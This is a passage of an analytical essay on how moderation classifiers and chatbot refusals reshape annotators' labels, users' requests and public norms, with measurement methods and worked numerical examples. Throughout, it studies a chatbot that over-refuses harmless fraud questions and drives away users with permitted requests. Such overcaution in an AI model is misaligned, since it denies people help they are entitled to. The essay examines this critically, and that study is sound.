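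Measures that protect moderators can have a similar effect on labels. In *HateBuffer* (2025), 80 people moderated hate speech on an invented news site using software that paraphrased offensive expressions and hid who the target was, unless they asked for the original. They rated comments as less severe when using it, and didn't feel better or less tired. They were often rating a milder text, so the lower ratings don't necessarily mean they had become less sensitive to hate speech. A company using such software should record which version the moderator read, or its classifier will learn that the original wording is less serious than it is.

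### Do people adopt a system's standards as their own?

Annotators often accept a label that a model suggests, but this doesn't show that their own standards have changed. Researchers have to test for that change using judgments people make without the suggestion.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people looked at groups of faces and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. The first participants leaned slightly towards "sad", and an AI trained on their answers leaned further. New participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Over time, even the answers they gave before seeing the AI's leaned more towards "sad". Exchanging answers with other people had much less effect. In another task, an accurate AI made people more accurate.

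This is close to norm change, since the bias carried over to faces for which people hadn't yet seen the AI's verdict. But an impression of a group of faces is very different from a moral view. People may also have been trying to answer correctly and assumed the AI's answers were right.

Other experiments test how chatbots affect moral judgments, which people presumably care about more. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed people the chatbot's advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Participants' judgments moved towards the advice, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated its influence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose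 chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

In both experiments, people judged the same dilemma or conflict that the chatbot had just discussed, so the results resemble a reviewer effect more than a change in general standards. The chatbots also gave advice, whereas a refusal often contains no argument. In a closer test, a chatbot would refuse some harmless questions about fraud for several weeks, and its users would then judge different questions without seeing any verdict. The test would also need a comparison group whose chatbot answered the questions, since news about scams could change both groups' judgments. Until someone runs such a test, it is plausible but unproven that refusals change what people think should be allowed.

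### When people sincerely agree with the classifier

Suppose that before launch most people thought a chatbot should answer the newsletter writer's question about fake celebrity accounts. After three years of refusals, most people think it shouldn't. They see no flag to defer to, and their answers are sincere. Is "unacceptable" now the correct label?

That depends first on what the label is supposed to record. If the policy permits explanations of how deception works, a reviewer who marks the question unacceptable has misapplied it, no matter how many people agree with him. But if a policy forbids whatever most users find offensive, the correct label changes when their views do, even if a classifier caused the change. Levari and colleagues similarly distinguish a shopper, who can reasonably count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, from a police officer, who shouldn't start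 calling jaywalking assault because violent crime has fallen.

Whether the company should change the policy is a harder question, and the company could consult three kinds of judgment.

The classifier can't have influenced judgments made before deployment, so they show what people thought when the chatbot hadn't yet treated the question as suspicious. But reviewers at that time may have read many blatant scams, which could have made the newsletter writer's question look milder than it would have on its own. The old majority would also be a poor guide if fraudsters later found an unforeseen way to use such answers. Always preferring the earliest labels would rule out moral progress, too. Levari and colleagues mention that some people see the widening of concepts such as bullying and prejudice as political correctness and others see it as social awakening, and their experiments don't show which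 view is right.

Judgments people make now, without seeing the classifier's verdict, come from those who have to live with the policy and may reflect real experience of fraud. Dismissing a sincere view just because something influenced it would be patronizing, since parents, teachers and newspapers influence everyone's views. But agreement produced by a classifier may be no evidence that the classifier is right. Suppose chatbots refuse the question in one country and answer it in another, similar country. If most people in each country come to agree with their own chatbots, they would have agreed with either rule, so their agreement gives little reason to prefer one rule to the other.

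The case is different if people can give reasons that don't depend on the refusals. Others can check a woman's claim that such answers helped fraudsters deceive her customers, whereas someone who says only that chatbots don't answer questions like that is repeating the classifier's decision. The company could also tell people that the early refusals were mistakes under its own policy, and ask again. If many of them changed their minds, their earlier agreement would count for less. Those who didn't might have forgotten how they saw the question before.

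Public deliberation on the written policy is the best way to bring out such reasons. Participants could read examples, hear from fraud victims and journalists, and decide on a rule for future cases. They could compare old and new labels and ask why they differ, which a reviewer with a few seconds per request can't do. The decision would also be dated and published, so people could challenge it.

But the participants have been exposed to the classifier as long as everyone else, and may have adopted its standards. Confident speakers can dominate, and a majority can agree on a rule that mainly burdens a few people. Deliberation is also far too slow for labeling individual items. Even after agreeing on a rule, people may apply it less strictly than its wording requires, as many did in the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, so the participants would need to agree on how to label a set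 of difficult examples as well as on the wording.

On balance, deliberation is the best basis for changing the policy, and the other two kinds of judgment are better used as evidence for it. A large gap between old and current labels gives the company a reason to reopen the question. Until it does, reviewers should keep applying the existing policy, or the classifier's mistakes could become policy without anyone deciding that they should.

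The company also has to invite people who stopped asking after being refused. The newsletter writer gave up asking about fraud after a few refusals, so she no longer appears in the logs, and a panel drawn from people who still ask the chatbot about fraud would probably leave her out.

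## Measuring which kind of shift has happened

To find out whether the requests or the judgments have changed, a company can have annotators label the same set of requests before launch and again later.

### Relabelling a fixed set

Suppose a company randomly samples 2,000 requests about online fraud before its classifier goes live, and annotators mark 30% of them unacceptable. A year later, it randomly splits its current annotators into two groups and gives both the same requests. Annotators who can't see the classifier's verdict mark 33% unacceptable, and those who can see it mark 38%.

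The texts haven't changed, so neither a composition shift nor a wording shift can explain these differences. The five-point difference between the two current groups is a reviewer effect, because annotators were randomly assigned to see the verdict or not. The other three points could come from norm change caused by the classifier, ordinary drift, or a different set of annotators.

The five points are a net figure and can hide a larger influence. If the classifier flags 800 of the 2,000 requests, the counts might look like this:

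| | Marked unacceptable without the verdict | With the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 800 flagged requests | 480 | 600 |
| 1,200 unflagged requests | 180 | 160 |
| All 2,000 | 660 (33%) | 760 (38%) |

The total rises by 100, but the verdict changed at least 140 labels, some of them towards "acceptable".

The three-point rise in "unacceptable" labels since launch is a net change of 60 requests. If 100 labels changed to "unacceptable" and 40 changed the other way, the rise has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. That margin understates the uncertainty if one strict annotator made half of the changes, so several people should label each request.

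Asking the first-round annotators to label again can help show whether staff turnover explains the rise. If they now also mark 33% as unacceptable, turnover probably isn't the cause. If they still mark 30% and only new recruits are stricter, the explanation is less clear, because the recruits may have been trained differently or may come from a public that has got used to refusals.

A random set contains many requests that nearly everyone judges the same way. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* recommends testing models on items they pass about half the time, because these locate a model's limits most precisely. Similarly, requests that annotators reject about half the time are probably best for detecting a change in their strictness. Under the paper's statistical model, a change that raises one request's rejection rate from 50% to 57% raises another's from 5% to only 6.5%.

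The company could therefore add a separate set of borderline requests. It should use one batch of labels to choose them and another to measure the starting share of objections. A request that drew two objections out of five by chance will probably draw fewer next time, which could make it look as if labelers had become more lenient.

Relabelling takes fairly little work, at 4,000 labels a year if one person in each group labels each request. But the set ages, and it can't show how annotators would judge a kind of fraud invented since launch. It also has to stay out of the training data, or the classifier will learn the old labels.

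### People who haven't used the system

A comparison group can help estimate how much of the three-point rise came from deployment. Suppose annotators in a similar country where the chatbot isn't available marked 31% of the same requests unacceptable before the launch and mark 33% now. That two-point rise happened without the chatbot, so deployment may account for only one of the three points.

This comparison assumes that both countries would have changed equally without the launch. Several rounds of labels from before the launch would make that assumption easier to check. The comparison also fails if people in the second country use other chatbots that refuse the same questions. If each country's change has a margin of error of 1.2 points, the margin for the difference is about 1.7, so the one-point difference could be due to chance.

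The company could run an experiment on its own reviewers by hiding the classifier's verdict from a random half of them for six months, then having everyone label the fixed set without it. Any difference between the two groups would be a lasting effect on the reviewers' own standards. The experiment wouldn't measure public opinion, though, and half of the reviewers would have to work without the classifier's help.

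Gower-Winter and colleagues built an automatic detector for performative drift, which is drift that a model causes, and tested it in settings that also contained ordinary drift. The three datasets in their demonstration had no known performative drift, so the researchers added it. Even with a reliable detector, the company would still have to find out whether users or reviewers had changed.

### Selective labels

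*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes another gap in the evidence. A court learns whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released him. The released defendants aren't a random sample, and the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file.

A method called contraction relies on differences in how lenient judges are. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80, an algorithm can choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. Researchers know how the other 80 behaved after release, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 80, provided that both judges see similar defendants.

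A moderation company is better off in one respect, because a reviewer can still label a blocked request. But nobody knows what the user would have done with an answer. That doesn't affect whether the policy permits the request, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants to know how much harm its refusals prevent.

Suppose the chatbot refuses 20% of requests about fraud, and investigators find that 2% of the answered ones led to a fraud. If the chatbot had answered every request, between 1.6% and 21.6% of them would have led to a fraud, depending on what the refused users would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions for replacing this range with a single estimate. Among cases with the same recorded features, those whose results were observed must turn out like those whose results were not, and every kind of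 case must have some chance of being observed.

The second condition fails for requests that the chatbot always refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes this point about human decisions. When experts find a type of case so obvious that they always decide it the same way, cases of that type never appear in the data.

Retraining only on accepted cases can fail badly. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one of two kinds of case, and all the accepted cases turn out well. Retraining then pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data include no cases of the other kind.

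Treating unchecked cases as negative causes a different error. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study medical data in which people who never had a diagnostic test are labelled healthy. A company does much the same if it counts every unreviewed post as acceptable. If its reviewers check one group's posts more often than another's, the first group will seem to break the rules more often, even when both break them at the same rate.

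### Random review with weights

To avoid these errors, reviewers need to read random samples of both allowed and blocked requests without seeing the classifier's decisions. The company can still review some kinds of request more often, as long as it corrects for this afterwards.

Inverse-probability weighting counts each reviewed request 1/q times, where q was its chance of review, so a request with a one-in-fifty chance represents fifty similar requests. The table applies this weighting to 10,000 invented requests about fraud from a year after the classifier's launch.

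| Requests | Number | Chance of review | Reviewed | Marked unacceptable | Weight | Estimated total unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, low score | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Allowed, near the threshold | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 3,000 | 25% | 750 | 675 | 4 | 2,700 |
| All | 10,000 | | 1,250 | 883 | | 4,100 |

Reviewers judged 71% of the requests they read to be unacceptable, but the estimate for all requests is 41%. A company that compared the 71% with the 30% from before launch would conclude that violations had more than doubled. The classifier lets through an estimated 1,400 of the 4,100 unacceptable requests in the table and blocks an estimated 300 of the 5,900 acceptable ones.

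Reviewing more requests doesn't remove the need for weights. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if a score determines which items people check, an estimate that ignores this selection can stay wrong however many items they check.

The main weakness of weighting is that an estimate can depend heavily on a few labels. The estimate of 400 unacceptable requests with low scores comes from eight labels, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 180 to 760. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a working system for sorting content by quality, uses such weights to estimate how many bad items pass automatically, and caps extreme weights. In the example, capping weights at 20 would make the estimate steadier but reduce it from 400 to 160, and the capped estimate would be too low on average.

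The company also has to record each item's chance of being reviewed and keep that chance above zero. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) analyses a filter that decides which of its own errors anyone will observe, and describes how high the chance must be as an open question. The answer depends on how fast the filter and the incoming items change.

Random review takes reviewers' time and exposes them to blocked material that may be distressing. It also can't represent users who have left, because reweighting the sample can't recover requests that were never sent.

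### Letting chance decide near the threshold

The company can randomize the threshold to measure how a refusal changes what people do next, which random review doesn't show. It might answer every fraud request that scores below 0.55, refuse every one above 0.65, and choose at random for those in between. It should make the random choice once per account, because otherwise a refused user could resend the same message until it got through.

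Suppose 12% of the refused accounts and 5% of the answered ones never ask about fraud again. With 1,000 accounts in each group, refusals would have driven away about 7% of these users, give or take 2.4 points. Comparing the two groups' later requests would also show whether refusals change how people phrase their requests. But the result applies only to requests scored between 0.55 and 0.65.

This is defensible for mild categories, such as rude jokes or questions about parody accounts, because the classifier was unsure and a wrong answer or refusal does little damage. It would be wrong to answer even one in a hundred requests for weapon instructions to see what people do with them, or to randomly refuse people who need urgent medical advice. For severe categories, the company could instead randomize the wording of the refusal, or compare cases on either side of the existing threshold, as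 the Wikipedia researchers did.

In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) weighs the losses from such learning against its later benefits. If individual differences don't matter, the best policy is to accept more cases at first and become stricter as labels accumulate. That suits a lender whose applicants stay much the same. A moderation company could narrow its random range over time, but if it stopped randomizing entirely, it wouldn't notice when users began to react differently.

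### Who left, who stayed and what they changed

The weighted sample and the fixed set are more useful together. Today's annotators, without seeing the classifier's verdict, mark 41% of current requests and 33% of old ones unacceptable. They apply the same standards to both, so the eight-point difference must come from a change in the requests.

Account records can divide it further. Suppose everyone sends the same number of requests, a quarter of the original users have stopped asking, and newcomers now make up half of all users. Today's annotators might judge the requests as follows.

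| Requests | Marked unacceptable | Change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old requests from all original users | 33% | | |
| Old requests from those who still ask | 36% | +3 | Some people left |
| Current requests from the same people | 39% | +3 | The same people write differently or want different things |
| Current requests from everyone | 41% | +2 | Newcomers joined |

Together, the departures and newcomers produce a composition shift of five points. The classifier may not have caused all of it, since people also leave because they have finished a project, and newcomers may have differed from existing users even before launch.

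The company can't tell from the table whether the people who stayed have changed their wording or their aims. Linking a refused request to the same account's next attempt helps, because fewer people change their aim within ten minutes than within a year. Reviewers then label each message separately, as described earlier for retries, and they have the same trouble recognizing disguised requests. Linking misses anyone who retries from another account, and it requires the company to keep records that connect people to sensitive questions, which some users would reasonably object to.

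Data from existing users can also mislead a company about everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that affect both an app's current users and its potential ones. In the worst case, current users appear to confirm the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. A company that studied only people who still ask about fraud could conclude that such questions are usually suspicious, even if most people who might ask them are honest.

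Staggered deployment gives a better estimate of how much of the change the classifier caused. The company could introduce the classifier in ten randomly chosen regions in January, ten more in April and the last ten in July. If the share of unacceptable requests rises by six percentage points in the first ten regions by the end of March and by two in the others, the classifier probably caused about four points of the rise in the first ten. The later launches serve as repeat tests.

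However, a fraudster who is refused in one region may use an account in another. This would raise the share in the second region, and the company would mistake part of its own effect for ordinary drift. Staggering also delays protection, so for severe categories the company should stagger only updates that keep the existing safeguards in place.

### How much the company can change people's behaviour

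An overall measure can help a company decide whether such feedback is large enough to worry about. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as a firm's ability to change the people who use its system:

P = the largest value, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a participant's current data, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart they are. The definition doesn't require knowing why people respond. The investigator chooses whose behaviour to study and which part of it to measure.

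Because P refers to the most influential action, the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on P. In the fixed-set example, showing the verdict changed at least 140 of 2,000 labels, so the company's power over annotators' labels is at least 7%. Bolder flags might have changed more labels. In the randomized threshold example, refusals drove away 7% of the borderline accounts, so the company's power over those users is also at least 7%. If those accounts are a tenth of all users, the lower bound for users as a whole is 0.7%.

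The measure also depends on what counts as a change. In a theoretical model by Hardt and colleagues, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can both have no performative power, because participants don't need to adapt to either. Users who have an equally good second chatbot might likewise switch to it instead of rewording their requests. The company would then have little power over how requests are worded but could still have a lot over who sends them.

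Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can hardly do better than to train on its current data. A firm with a lot of power may be able to reduce its errors by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A moderation company with a lot of power over annotators has reason to distrust its labels, as in the earlier coin example.

### Learning the effect from old predictions

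A company might hope to estimate these effects from its existing logs, without a new experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when this is possible. They want to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for an item x if someone sets its prediction to ŷ. For reviewers, it is the share who would reject a given text if they saw a given score.

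Ordinary logs usually can't supply this, because a classifier gives the same text the same score every time. In the coin example, the stable classifier scored requests for steps at 75%, and reviewers rejected 75% of them. Three very different groups of reviewers could have produced this result.

| Rejections without a score | How far reviewers move per ten points of score | Rejections when the score is 75% |
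|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 points | 75% |
| 70% | 2 points | 75% |
| 65% | 4 points | 75% |

Randomly varying the scores that reviewers see solves the problem. If some of these requests, chosen at random, show a score of 70% and the others show 80%, the two groups' rejection rates can be compared. If reviewers reject 74% of the first group and 76% of the second, their rejection rate rises two points for every ten-point increase in the score. In this simple model, they would reject 70% without a score. Showing people altered scores does little harm in a labelling exercise that doesn't decide any live case, though it sounds objectionable.

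Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify two other conditions. One is that the prediction takes only a few values, such as flagged or unflagged. Outcomes should then jump at the threshold, which is the idea behind regression discontinuity. Extending the result to cases far from the threshold also requires that a flag add the same amount to the outcome in every case.

The other assumption is that the classifier is more complicated than the direct relation between item and outcome. Suppose the outcome depends directly on x alone, but the prediction also contains x². Any dependence of the outcome on x² must then come through the prediction. This assumption seems risky for moderation, because people's reactions to a sentence may be at least as complicated as the classifier's score.

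The researchers tested all three conditions on census data with added effects of prediction. When a condition held, a model given the old predictions as input forecast the results of a new predictor about as well as a model trained on the new predictor's own data. When none held, including the old predictions made the forecasts worse. The researchers therefore recommend recording predictions and using the results to plan small updates instead of large ones.

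The method assumes that the inputs stay the same, which rules out composition and wording shifts. It also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. It therefore suits reviewer effects best, provided that reviewers don't discuss the scores.

### From pattern to response

A company can test these measurements on simulated traffic before relying on them. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* includes a generator that changes one chosen part of the process that produces the data, so the company can check whether its methods identify the right cause. Real traffic may show several of the patterns below at once, and the company should estimate the size of each before choosing a response.

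| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| On the fixed set, annotators who see the verdict differ from those who don't | Reviewer effect | Relabel blind, then retrain on the new labels |
| Blind labels on the fixed set change, but the comparison group's don't | Norm change that deployment may have caused | Ask the people responsible for the policy whether to revise it; keep applying the existing policy until they decide |
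| Blind labels change equally in both groups | Ordinary drift, or changes in annotators' training | Check the training first; consider revising the policy if the change is real |
| Labels on the fixed set are steady, but refusals drive away people with permitted requests | Composition shift | Change the refusal message so that it invites an explanation; refuse fewer borderline requests |
| Labels on the fixed set are steady, but newcomers send more forbidden requests | Composition shift | Retrain on a weighted random sample, without changing the standard for labels |
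| After a refusal, the same accounts reword permitted requests so that they look worse | Wording shift by honest users | Change the refusal message to ask about purpose |
| After a refusal, the same accounts send forbidden requests that look better | Wording shift through disguise | Retrain on linked attempts that people have labelled |
| The raw share of unacceptable labels rises, but the weighted share doesn't | A change in which requests reviewers see | Leave the model alone |
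| All differences are within their margins of error | No measurable shift | Leave the model alone and measure again later |
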